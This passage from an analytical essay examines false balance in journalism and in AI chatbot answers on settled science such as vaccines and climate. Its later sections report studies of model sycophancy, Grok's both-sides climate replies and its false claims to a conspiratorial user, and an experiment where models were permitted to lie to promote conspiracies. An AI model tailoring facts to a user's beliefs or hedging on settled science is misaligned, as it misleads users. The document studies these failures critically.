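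One weakness of the count is that Boykoff and Boykoff compare the newspapers with a scientific consensus that was getting stronger. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, wrote that the warming observed by then could be largely natural, and that unequivocal detection of a stronger greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. By 2001 it had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. Some of the balanced stories from the early 1990s may therefore have reflected real uncertainty about warming to date, though the same story would have been hard to defend in 2002.

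Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how the stories covered action. Of 367 relevant stories, 78.20 per cent gave roughly equal attention to different approaches, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory, and Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that their findings on the science are significant but objects that the pair conflate scientific findings with what ought to be done. The objection is right. How strictly a government should regulate emissions is partly a question of values, so the 78.20 per cent is not evidence of false balance in the way that the 52.65 per cent is. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who says that equal weight is a fundamental check on bias in political and social stories and causes trouble only in scientific ones.

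Newspapers have improved since then. In a 2007 follow-up, Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers still diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but no longer did so significantly in 2005 and 2006. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), Lucy McAllister, Boykoff and colleagues coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries, and judged about 90 per cent of them accurate on the human contribution to climate change. A few conservative papers did noticeably worse. The political scientist Eric Merkley, who studied several issues on which experts agree, likewise found that the amount of false balance varied with an outlet's politics. Both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasise the experts' arguments when politicians from the other party resisted the consensus.

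Coverage is more skewed outside the established press. In 2019, Alexander Petersen and colleagues compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 prominent climate scientists and found that the contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more media articles. The gap was only about 1 per cent in mainstream outlets, so most of it came from newer sites and blogs. Even near-equal visibility overrepresents the contrarians, who are a small minority of those who publish on the subject.

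### What balanced articles do to readers

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested whether balanced articles mislead readers, which counting stories can't show. They randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of article: claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, claims against a link only, claims for a link only, or something unrelated. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that they were less certain because they thought experts were divided, as the mechanism above predicts.

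*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a companion experiment of similar design with 320 undergraduates. Students who read the balanced article were also less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated. Their answers about hypothetical children are weak evidence of what parents will do, but even a small change in vaccination behaviour matters.

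Some experiments from those years had different results. In one from 2004, described by Koehler, adding a dissenting expert to a newspaper article had no reliable effect on how certain readers thought the science was. In another, from 2012, reading articles with opposing views made people less certain about one scientific issue and more certain about another.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) measured the effect of false balance by asking 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97 per cent. Those who read no article guessed 68.9 per cent on average. Those who first read a mock news story, in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it, guessed 63.5 per cent. This difference only just reached statistical significance,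 and it was larger among people who strongly supported free markets. The article had no significant effect on whether readers accepted that people were warming the climate, or on their support for climate policy.

Reading one falsely balanced article seems to change people's views of what experts believe more readily than it changes their own beliefs. Five points is a small loss from one article, but people who read similar articles for years could lose more, and none of these experiments tests that.

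These readers had some excuse, because the article was usually their only new information about what experts thought. Koehler wanted to know whether balance would still mislead people who could see exactly how the experts were divided.

In his first set of studies, Koehler showed about 740 people tables of how many reviews of ten unnamed films were positive, mixed or negative. Critics had loved five of the films and were divided on the other five. Participants estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Some also saw excerpts from its most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. These excerpts should not have changed the estimates much, since the table already included both reviews. But the people who read them distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. When Koehler had participants rate each excerpt to ensure they read it, their estimates averaged 84.0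 for the films critics loved and 53.5 for the others, compared with 88.9 and 53.8 among people who saw only the tables.

His second study used the economists' panel, with 393 people each judging one statement. The economists largely agreed on two statements and were divided on the other two, one of which was about the minimum wage. On one of the agreed statements, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed. Everyone saw the percentages, and some people also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments made little difference to how much agreement people saw on the divided statements. On the other two, people who had read the comments thought there was less agreement and were less inclined to think it was enough to guide government policy. One of the dissenters disputed the claim that letting taxis charge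 more at busy times raises consumer welfare, but still called the pricing "probably a good policy".

Koehler offers several explanations for this distortion. People may fail to discount a comment that somebody chose because it was unusual. Seeing two positions may lead them to imagine the experts in two camps and push their estimate towards the middle. The conflict may also make them feel uncertain. His experiments don't separate these explanations, and they concern films and economics, not vaccines or the climate, where people's own opinions are stronger. But his materials distorted people's judgement even though they stated where expert opinion lay, and so were not falsely balanced by the strict definition.

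### Telling readers where the evidence lies

Sharon Dunwoody, who studied science journalism, proposed in 2005 that reporters keep quoting more than one view but also find out "where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell the audience. This is called *weight-of-evidence reporting*. The reporter has to find out what most experts think and why, not decide what is true. The American broadcaster NPR put a similar rule in its ethics handbook.

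Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested the idea in three experiments on climate change. People who read a contrarian view gave lower estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read a view that matched the consensus, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement of where the weight of evidence lay, and in some cases these people ended up closer to the scientists' view. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp thought such statements would let journalists report a consensus accurately and still include fringe voices if they considered that important.

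Cook and colleagues put the information before the article instead. Readers who first learned that several studies had found 97 per cent agreement guessed 86.1 per cent after reading the falsely balanced story, while readers who saw only the story guessed 63.5 per cent. Some of that difference must come from people repeating a number they had just read. The readers given the figure were only slightly more accepting that people are warming the climate, at 3.52 on the rating scale against 3.25. Other readers were first told how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. They guessed 70.0 per cent, about the same as people who had read no story.

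These results look more hopeful than Koehler's but don't contradict them, because the experiments make different comparisons. Cook and colleagues compared readers of a balanced story who knew the consensus with readers of the same story who didn't, and found that the information helped. Koehler compared people who knew the experts' views with people who knew them and also read a comment from each side, and found that the comments did harm. Cook and colleagues had no group that learned of the consensus without reading the balanced story, so their experiment can't show how much harm the false balance still did to readers who knew the consensus.

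The form of the information also matters. Koehler cites earlier work suggesting that a vague statement, such as saying that an expert is in the minority, does not entirely undo the effect of false balance. In another experiment he cites, the numbers did more to protect readers' own beliefs about vaccines and autism when they appeared with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested whether showing the weight of evidence by inviting more scientists to a television debate reduces a denier's influence. The 887 participants, nearly all German students, watched a mock debate about vaccinating against an invented disease, with either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. Watching the debate made people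 less favourable to the vaccine in every experiment. They found no reliable evidence that outnumbering the denier five to one helped, even when all the guests spoke.

The harm was smaller when an advocate directly answered the denier's claims. It was also smaller when viewers had read a short explanation of false balance beforehand. In the last experiment, this warning protected their confidence in the vaccine and their intention to have it, but did not significantly protect their general attitude to it. The warning's effects were small, and students may respond to such a warning better than other people.

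If a reply gives the claim that vaccines cause autism as much space as the evidence against it, a closing sentence about the consensus will probably help but may not repair all the damage. It seems safer to say first what the evidence shows, with a number if there is a good one, and to answer the false claim where it appears. The participants in these experiments were not reading chatbot replies, and researchers have tested separately whether language models produce false balance.

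### The BBC and due impartiality

The BBC has a duty of "due impartiality", which means impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject. This duty never required equal time for every opinion. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, its governing body at the time. He thought the coverage was generally good but criticised the BBC for applying its guidelines too rigidly and giving undue attention to marginal opinions, including on climate change.

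The BBC began to hold workshops on the problem for its journalists. In 2014 the Trust told it to try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make that clear to audiences, which is close to Dunwoody's proposal. Katrina vanden Heuvel, in *The Distorting Reality of 'False Balance' in the Media*, welcomed this as a rare case of a major news organisation addressing a common fault.

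The policy didn't prevent every failure. In August 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic, wrongly claimed on the BBC's *Today* programme that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade, and the presenter did not challenge him. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled the following year that the BBC had broken its rules on accuracy. The lack of a correction was a bigger problem than Lawson's appearance, and Schmid and colleagues' results on rebuttal suggest that a correction would have done some good.

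Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *'Both sides’ journalism does not always show us the truth* quotes David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, as saying that flat-earthers will not get as much space as people who think the earth is round, but that it might very occasionally be appropriate to interview one. He added that the BBC would "need to address it more" if many people believed in a flat earth. This is sensible if addressing a belief means correcting it, but not if it means interviewing more believers.

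### Wikipedia and due weight

Wikipedia's volunteers faced the same problem without an editor-in-chief to settle arguments. Their neutrality policy requires an article to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. They call this *due weight*. It does not depend on how common a view is among the public or Wikipedia's editors.

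Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, explained the idea in 2003 with a practical test. If a majority of experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority hold it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If only a tiny minority hold it, it does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about that view. The article on the earth therefore doesn't weigh modern arguments that the planet is flat, but a separate article describes the people who believe this and makes clear that they are mistaken.

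The formal definition of the Overton window puts every answer either in the set or out of it. Due weight solves this problem by letting a view have a chapter, a paragraph, a sentence or nothing, and readers can infer something about the view's standing from the length and wording. Each decision also matters less, because an editor who is unsure about a minority view can give it a sentence instead of choosing between covering it fully and leaving it out.

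But the rule shifts much of the difficulty to choosing reliable sources, and editors argue at length about which newspapers and journals qualify. Medical reviews are an obvious choice for a question about vaccines. If the question is whether a tax is fair, a count of published opinions would partly reflect who gets published, and it would not be evidence that either side is right.

### Dissenters who turn out to be right

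Reporters and editors who give views space in proportion to their current support will give little to a dissenter who is right before others agree. In the early 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to acid and stress. Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium was a major cause. A reporter going by the weight of evidence in 1984 would have described their idea as an unproven minority view, but they were right, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

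That description would have been correct, because Marshall and Warren had suggestive evidence but had not yet shown that killing the bacterium cured ulcers. Under the rule, a reporter could still have explained their hypothesis and what would confirm it. They persuaded other doctors through papers in medical journals and then clinical trials, and by 1994 an American government panel was recommending antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Coverage that followed the weight of evidence would have changed as the evidence did. Giving Marshall and Warren equal space in 1984 would have helped readers only if reporters could have told them apart from the many other dissenters of the time who were wrong.

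The reply is weaker when the sources are slow to change. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse tried to correct Wikipedia's article on the 1886 trial that followed the Haymarket bombing in Chicago. The article said the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing. Messer-Kruse knew from the trial record that the prosecution had called more than a hundred witnesses and presented chemical evidence about the bomb. Other editors reversed his changes because most published histories said otherwise, and he recounted in 2012 that they kept objecting even after he published a book on the trial.

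Anyone could have checked the transcript to see whether the prosecution presented evidence. The editors counted histories instead, which was a poor substitute because historians who repeat one another add nothing to the evidence. They made the same mistake as the people in *The Illusion of Consensus* while following a rule against false balance. They would have applied due weight better by asking how many of those historians had read the transcript.

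## How language models answer questions that science has settled

Newspaper reporters produced false balance by looking for a second voice. Chatbots may produce it for a different reason, which is that developers train them partly on which replies people like. Researchers have therefore worried about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to match what the user seems to want to hear. For example, if a user mentions doubts about climate science, a sycophantic model might say "scientists hold a range of views" instead of "people are warming the planet".

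In most tests of single questions about vaccines or the climate, models haven't retreated in this way. Results are worse in long conversations, for chatbots that have information about the user, and for some versions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Misleading replies that contain no false statement

Suppose a parent asks whether the measles vaccine could have caused their son's autism. A chatbot might reply that the link is still debated, that many parents have noticed changes after a vaccination, and that some people want more studies. All of this could be true, since people do still argue about the link. But the parent will probably take "still debated" to mean that scientists are divided, which they aren't. The reply also leaves out the large studies that found no link.

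A sentence-by-sentence check of that reply would find no errors, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated grader that could catch it. The paper defines sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement and counts hedging as one way of agreeing. The grader first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, refuted, contested or based on values. It then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. "Still debated" would be a poor response to the claim that vaccines cause autism, but a fair one to the claim that a higher minimum wage costs jobs.

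The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 examples. But it has to classify a claim as refuted or contested before it can grade the reply, so the problem of where to draw that boundary remains.

### Three small models and a sceptical user

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, by Minjong Cheon, tested whether a user's doubts push models towards false balance. It used three models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and a model from the French company Mistral. All three are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

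The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some were about an established fact, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief, which a good reply would correct. Cheon wrote each question in five ways and combined it with one of four signals from the user: neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The concerned user served as a control, because if a model reacted to anyone with feelings about the climate, and not to sceptics in particular, concern should have changed its replies too. The paper reports 135,000 replies to single questions.

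An automated judge graded each reply from 0 to 3 on fidelity to the consensus and on false balance. Fidelity grades stayed near the top of the scale and false-balance grades near the bottom, however sceptical the user was. Cheon concludes that the scale was too coarse. That may be right, but the grades are also the paper's most direct evidence that the models rarely gave false balance.

To pick up smaller changes, Cheon measured how often the replies used language that asserts the consensus, hedges, or presents two sides. On climate change, Llama's score for assertion rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's score rose by 0.054 and Mistral's by only 0.002. A user's concern made almost no difference to any model's score. Llama's hedging and two-sided language did not reliably increase. A judge comparing pairs of Llama's replies found the reply to the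 sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Llama responded to climate scepticism by restating the science more firmly, the opposite of what people worried about sycophancy would expect. It was less firm about vaccines. Under strong scepticism, its assertion score on vaccine facts rose by 0.049, less than half the rise for climate facts. Its score on vaccine myths fell by 0.050, whereas its score on climate myths rose by 0.133. A parent who doubts vaccines would therefore get a slightly weaker correction of vaccine myths from Llama than a neutral user would.

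Cheon considers this the most important result because the stakes are highest for vaccines. The result is a reason to test models on more than one subject, but a small drop in assertive language does not show that Llama presented the myth as credible. Qwen's replies on vaccine facts also changed about as much as its replies on climate facts.

Cheon also ran a harder test, a conversation in which the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns and ended by talking of a conspiracy. Llama's average assertiveness hardly changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, because two opposite changes largely offset each other. Its statements of established facts weakened by 0.38, and on some questions they went from the most assertive grade to the least. Its corrections of myths became stronger by 0.50. Overall, Qwen weakened by 0.22, while Mistral became firmer by 0.17. Llama's weakening on facts is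 the closest the paper comes to showing a model retreat from settled science, and a single-question test would have missed it.

Cheon also used a simple classifier to tell from the models' internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. It was 100 per cent accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72 per cent accurate for Mistral. Cheon infers that Mistral's replies stayed the same because the model barely detected the user's doubt. If so, those unchanged replies are a poor guide to how it behaves when the doubt is more obvious. Mistral's change over the longer conversation fits this explanation. Cheon also tried to show that the internal activity caused the differences in Llama's replies, but the results were inconclusive.

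These results need repeating, preferably by other researchers and on larger models. Scores based on particular words can miss a firm statement that uses other words, and the conversations covered a modest number of questions. The paper describes its 135,000 replies as 3 models times 3 subjects times 22,500 conditions, which would come to 202,500.

### Yes-or-no answers on the climate

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including much stronger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In some prompts, a user said whether they believed climate change is primarily caused by human activity, then asked the model whether it is. These prompts asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation.

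When the user denied that people were the main cause of climate change, the models contradicted them in 92.1 per cent of 240 answers, agreed in 7.9 per cent and never avoided taking a side. Some of the apparent agreement may come from the wording, since half of these prompts asked whether climate change is *not* primarily caused by human activity, and a "yes" or "no" to a negative question is easy to misread.

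The paper nevertheless lists climate change among the topics with significant confirmation bias, because the models agreed with the user in 54 per cent of answers overall. That figure averages 7.9 per cent for users who were wrong and 100 per cent for users who were right. A model that agreed with every correct user and contradicted every mistaken one would score 50 per cent, so the extra four points come entirely from answers that agreed with mistaken users. The 54 per cent is therefore misleading as evidence that chatbots generally defer to climate sceptics.

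Direct instructions had a larger effect. Adas and colleagues had some users say they believed people were the main cause, then ask the model to focus on reasons and evidence either for or against their view. The models followed the instruction in 180 of 240 answers. Only 120 of the 240 requests were for support, so at least 60 of the 120 answers to requests for a challenge denied that people are the main cause. When the user was a denier, the models followed the instruction in about 50 per cent of answers, the same rate they would have reached by always giving the correct answer.

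Someone who accepts the science and wants to hear the other side may therefore get a false answer more easily than someone who rejects the science. It is legitimate to ask for the best contrarian case, for example to prepare for a debate. But the user also asked what causes climate change, and a good reply would have given the contrarian arguments without giving a false answer to that question.

Because the prompt required a yes-or-no answer, this experiment is better at detecting a model that abandons the scientific consensus than one that obscures it with qualifications.

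### Vaccine myths and health questions

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) put eleven myths to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and let them answer in full. The myths came from a collection by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. A "curious skeptic" asked whether each myth was true, while a "convinced believer" claimed that experts agreed with it and asked the chatbot to compile evidence for it.

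Two medical experts, who did not know which chatbot had written each reply, judged that all 66 replies refuted the myth. This is a strong result given how forceful the second prompt is, but the study tested only one message per conversation and used short, well-known myths. All the researchers work for Pfizer, a vaccine manufacturer. They date their prompts to July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the model name must be wrong.

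The replies to the convinced believer were harder to read. On a standard scale where lower scores mean harder text, GPT-5's average fell from 35.9 to 30.1 and Claude's fell from 27.2 to 21.0, a level suited to university graduates. A correct rebuttal may not help the people who most need it if they can't follow it.

Chatbots still make mistakes on vaccines. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski put 90 multiple-choice questions to four chatbots for *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (2026). Gemini answered 98 per cent correctly and ChatGPT 86 per cent. However, wrong answers on such a test are factual errors, and we can learn little from them about balance.

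The worst results come from a wider audit of health advice. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots. They rated half of the 250 answers problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* says they paid particular attention to false balance between claims with and without scientific support. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes their criticism of "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information".

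The 50 per cent includes inaccurate and incomplete answers, so it doesn't measure how common false balance was. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Two example questions in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) show why. "Does 5G cause cancer?" has a well-known answer that health agencies have published many times, while "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" attracts a lot of enthusiastic writing and much less good research.

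Open-ended questions were riskier than closed ones, producing 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, perhaps because a request for a list or an overview gives a chatbot more chances to include something that doesn't belong. The researchers designed the questions to draw out bad advice, and all five models are now old. Hedrih lists the version of ChatGPT as 3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022 and which was already old when the audit was done. The audit is good evidence that chatbots have given falsely balanced answers, but poor evidence of how often current chatbots do.

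### Grok and the climate

The clearest example of false balance on the climate comes from Grok. In May 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who had tested chatbots for years, noticed that its answers had changed. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes a reply that criticized extreme rhetoric on both sides and added: "Neither 'we’re all gonna die' nor 'it’s all a hoax' holds up." ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini gave the scientific consensus.

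Grok was asked whether climate change is an urgent threat, which depends partly on values. Its point that the answer varies with geography and timeframe was defensible. But it also presented two extremes as opposite errors. Both are false, but pairing them this way suggests that the truth lies about halfway between them, and the scientific evidence doesn't support a position anywhere near halfway to "hoax". A few days later, Grok gave a more careful answer that distinguished the survival of the planet from the risks to people and vulnerable species.

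By November 2025, another climate scientist had found Grok surprisingly accurate about climate change, vaccines and evolution when people questioned it on the social network X (Hausfather 2025, *Consensus machines*). He based this on what he had seen there, not on a systematic test.

Grok's answers also depended on what it had learned about the user. The campaign group Global Witness tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two invented users, one who trusted mainstream institutions and one who preferred alternative sources and had conspiratorial beliefs. Neither user mentioned the climate. According to the group's account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the replies ranged from sticking to the science to encouraging the user to follow climate deniers. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that Grok gave the conspiratorial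 user false information, including a description of people at the UN climate talks as "globalist parasites".

That is worse than false balance, because the user got only the wrong side. It may also explain why Hausfather and Global Witness reached such different conclusions within a month. Grok's accurate answers in public exchanges on X do not rule out misleading answers to a user it treats as sceptical of science.

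### Three possible causes

When a chatbot does give false balance on a settled question, the cause could be deference to the user, training that rewards balance, or unbalanced sources. Each would need a different remedy.

Researchers have studied deference more than any other cause. A single sceptical message had little effect in the experiments on climate and vaccines, but information about the user seems to have more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a matching profile of the user just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. The messages covered moral claims and people's opinions of themselves as well as facts, so the rise on settled science could be larger or smaller. Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, so this test is more relevant than one that starts with an empty history.

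A common explanation for deference is that people reward it when they rate replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three collections of such ratings and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers five countries. Much of the preference was reasonable. In the first two collections, the gap was over 14 points for accurate factual claims, where agreeing with the user is correct. A model might still learn from these ratings to agree with inaccurate claims too.

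Training that rewards balance could cause false balance even when the user expresses no opinion. A model trained to present several sides on abortion might do the same for evolution. Consistent with this, Lake and colleagues found that preference training made a small Llama 2 model answer "both" far more often on a set of questions that included one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Cheon's results count against this explanation, because the newer models rarely gave false balance to neutral users.

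Dessler suspected a more deliberate version of this cause. *What We’re Up Against*, from NCSE, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution and climate science, quotes his speculation that xAI had "specifically programmed" Grok 3 to give a both-sides response. When a reporter asked Grok about the change in tone, Grok's answer supported this suspicion, but that is weak evidence because chatbots often give plausible but wrong accounts of how they work. The sudden difference from earlier versions of Grok is better evidence, though it doesn't show what xAI intended.

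Unbalanced sources are the least studied of the three. Many chatbots search the web and add what they find to the user's question before replying. Hausfather explains that this usually moves the answer towards whatever the retrieved pages support, making it more accurate if they are scientific reports and less accurate if they are not. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact saw searching help when chatbots that had been wrong about some fake and miscaptioned images in the news gave correct answers after it published its fact checks.

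Those hoaxes were recent, and there was little else to find about them. A search about the climate can return plenty of material from both scientists and contrarians, and contrarians get more coverage than scientists once newer sites and blogs are included. A chatbot that summarised the results evenly would reproduce that imbalance even if it weren't deferring to the user. To avoid this, it would need to apply something like Wikipedia's rule of due weight to its search results.

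Researchers could separate the three causes by asking a model the same question with and without a sign of the user's doubts, and with and without search results whose mix of views they controlled. False balance that appeared with a neutral user and no search would suggest that training was the cause. If it appeared only when half the retrieved pages were contrarian, the sources would be the cause.

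### Effects on what users believe

False balance in a chatbot's reply matters mainly if it changes what people think. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with members of the public. The models had their usual safeguards, but the researchers' instructions allowed them to lie. The models substantially raised belief when they argued for a conspiracy and lowered it when they argued against. People in the pro-conspiracy group rated the model as more informative than the other group did, and trusted AI more afterwards.

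Later corrections reversed the rise in belief. Arguing against the conspiracy also produced more of the large changes than arguing for it did. Arguments against it greatly improved participants' mock social media posts, while arguments for it had little effect on them.

The models' replies in this experiment were meant to persuade people of one side, so a reply that only calls vaccine safety "still debated" could have a much smaller effect. The closest evidence still comes from newspaper articles, such as the mock climate story that Cook and colleagues tested. Researchers could repeat that experiment with chatbot replies in place of the story.

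## Unsettled questions and questions that mix facts with values

Researchers can grade a chatbot's reply on whether vaccines cause autism because the question is empirical and they know the answer. But no study could fully answer a parent who asks, "Should my state end school vaccine mandates?" This is a *mixed question*, one whose answer depends on both facts and values. Stating the facts and then giving a range of views on the values helps, but whoever writes the answer still has to make several difficult judgements.

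### Taking apart a question about vaccine mandates

American states have long required children to get certain vaccines before starting school, with exemptions for medical reasons and, in most states, for religious or personal ones. In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that the state would work to end all its vaccine mandates.

Some of the relevant facts are settled. Two doses of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) are about 97 per cent effective at preventing measles, and the vaccine does not cause autism. Measles sometimes kills. The Korea Times' *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026) reports that about 7,700 people in the United States have caught it since 2025 and 13 have died, or between one and two per thousand cases. Even this count depends on how a measles death is defined. By mid-November, states had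 reported 10 measles deaths in 2026 and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed six. The CDC had begun requiring a review of death certificates, according to AP's *CDC director draws doubts from employees and ire from legislators*.

Measles stops spreading only when nearly everyone is immune. If one case would infect R other people in a population with no immunity, each case will infect fewer than one person, on average, once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R. Estimates of R for measles usually run from 12 to 18. If R is 15, the threshold is about 93 per cent, and because the vaccine is not perfect, about 96 per cent of people would need to have it. The Pan American Health Organization ties the elimination of measles to at least 95 per cent coverage in every community. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that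 coverage among American kindergartners fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26.

Nobody knows how much further coverage would fall if a particular state ended its mandate. California ended exemptions for personal beliefs in 2016, and the share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8 to 95.6 per cent in a year. But California was also pressing schools to stop admitting children with incomplete records, and removing a mandate may not have the opposite effect of tightening one. Comparisons with other countries don't settle the question either. Neither Sweden nor England requires vaccines for school, yet more than 90 per cent of Swedish children get both doses of MMR, while only about 84 per cent of children in England have had both by the age of five.

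Even if everyone agreed that ending the mandate would cut coverage by three percentage points and cause some extra outbreaks, they could still disagree about whether parents or the state should decide on a child's medical treatment. They might also disagree about how much risk other families may impose on a classmate with leukaemia who can't have the vaccine, or whether it is fair to keep children out of school because of their parents' decision.

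An answer that keeps these parts separate might read as follows.

> The MMR vaccine prevents most measles cases, and large studies in several countries have found that it doesn't cause autism, so autism is not a good reason to end the mandate. The main uncertainty is how many parents would stop vaccinating without it. Measles spreads easily once coverage drops below about 95 per cent, and the national figure for kindergartners is 92.4 per cent. If your state is already below 95, even a small fall would probably mean more outbreaks. People who accept all of this still disagree about the mandate. Some want to keep it because it protects babies and sick children who can't have the vaccine. Others think parents should make medical decisions for their children, and that the state should persuade them instead of keeping unvaccinated children out of school. A third group would keep the requirement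 but exempt parents who object on grounds of conscience, perhaps after a talk with a doctor. Evidence on coverage in your state could help you decide if you would support a mandate only when it makes a large difference, but it probably won't change your mind if you think the state has no right to require vaccination whatever the effect.

The reply mentions autism only to rule it out as a reason, because many people who ask about mandates will have heard the claim that vaccines cause it. It then gives three positions compatible with the facts and identifies which depend on the missing evidence.

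Facts and values are still not completely separate. If the reply had called the vaccine "safe", it would have combined a measurement with a verdict. The MMR vaccine causes a fever-related seizure in roughly one child in 3,000 to 4,000, and doctors overwhelmingly consider this an acceptable risk for protection against measles. Giving the rate as well as the verdict lets readers decide whether they agree. Starting with outbreaks instead of parents' objections also gives one side a slight advantage, and no order avoids this altogether.

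### How a non-expert can recognise expert consensus

The reply's statement about autism contradicts what the CDC now states on its website. Anyone who writes such a reply, or trains a model to write it, therefore needs a way to recognise expert consensus that doesn't require expertise.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree, each with weaknesses:

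- The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but may not understand them and may mistake skill in debate for knowledge.
- The novice can see how many other experts agree with each side. Numbers help only if those experts formed their views at least partly independently. A guru's thousand followers, who believe whatever he tells them, add nothing to his word.
- Degrees, posts and the opinions of colleagues show whom other experts consider competent. They are less useful if the dispute is about whether the whole field is mistaken.
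- Money and prior commitments can bias an expert. These are often easy to discover, but both sides may have them.
- An expert's track record is perhaps the best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on time. On many questions, though, no such event ever comes.

Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that ordinary people with access to the web can do this well enough for questions of public policy. She proposed that they rank speakers by expertise, from laypeople through scientists in unrelated fields to active researchers and leaders in the field. They should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as a hidden conflict of interest, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or repeating a claim after others have refuted it. If nearly all the qualified people who pass these tests agree, there is a consensus. Anderson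 applied this method to global warming and found the answer easy to reach.

Her tests are practical, but some require the knowledge they are supposed to replace. For example, a layperson can't tell that someone is repeating a refuted claim without knowing that the refutation succeeded. The tests also assume that the institutions which award credentials and summarise research are doing their job. Most people skip the tests and look up what a respected institution says, but in November 2025 that stopped working for the question of whether vaccines cause autism.

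### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For most of its history the CDC was an obvious place to look for the consensus on vaccines. Its page *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) said that researchers had found no links between autism and any vaccine ingredient. The agency rewrote the page on 19 November 2025. The current *Autism and Vaccines* says that evidence does not support the statement "vaccines do not cause autism", because researchers have not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to infants. Asuka Koda of CNN reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed the change.

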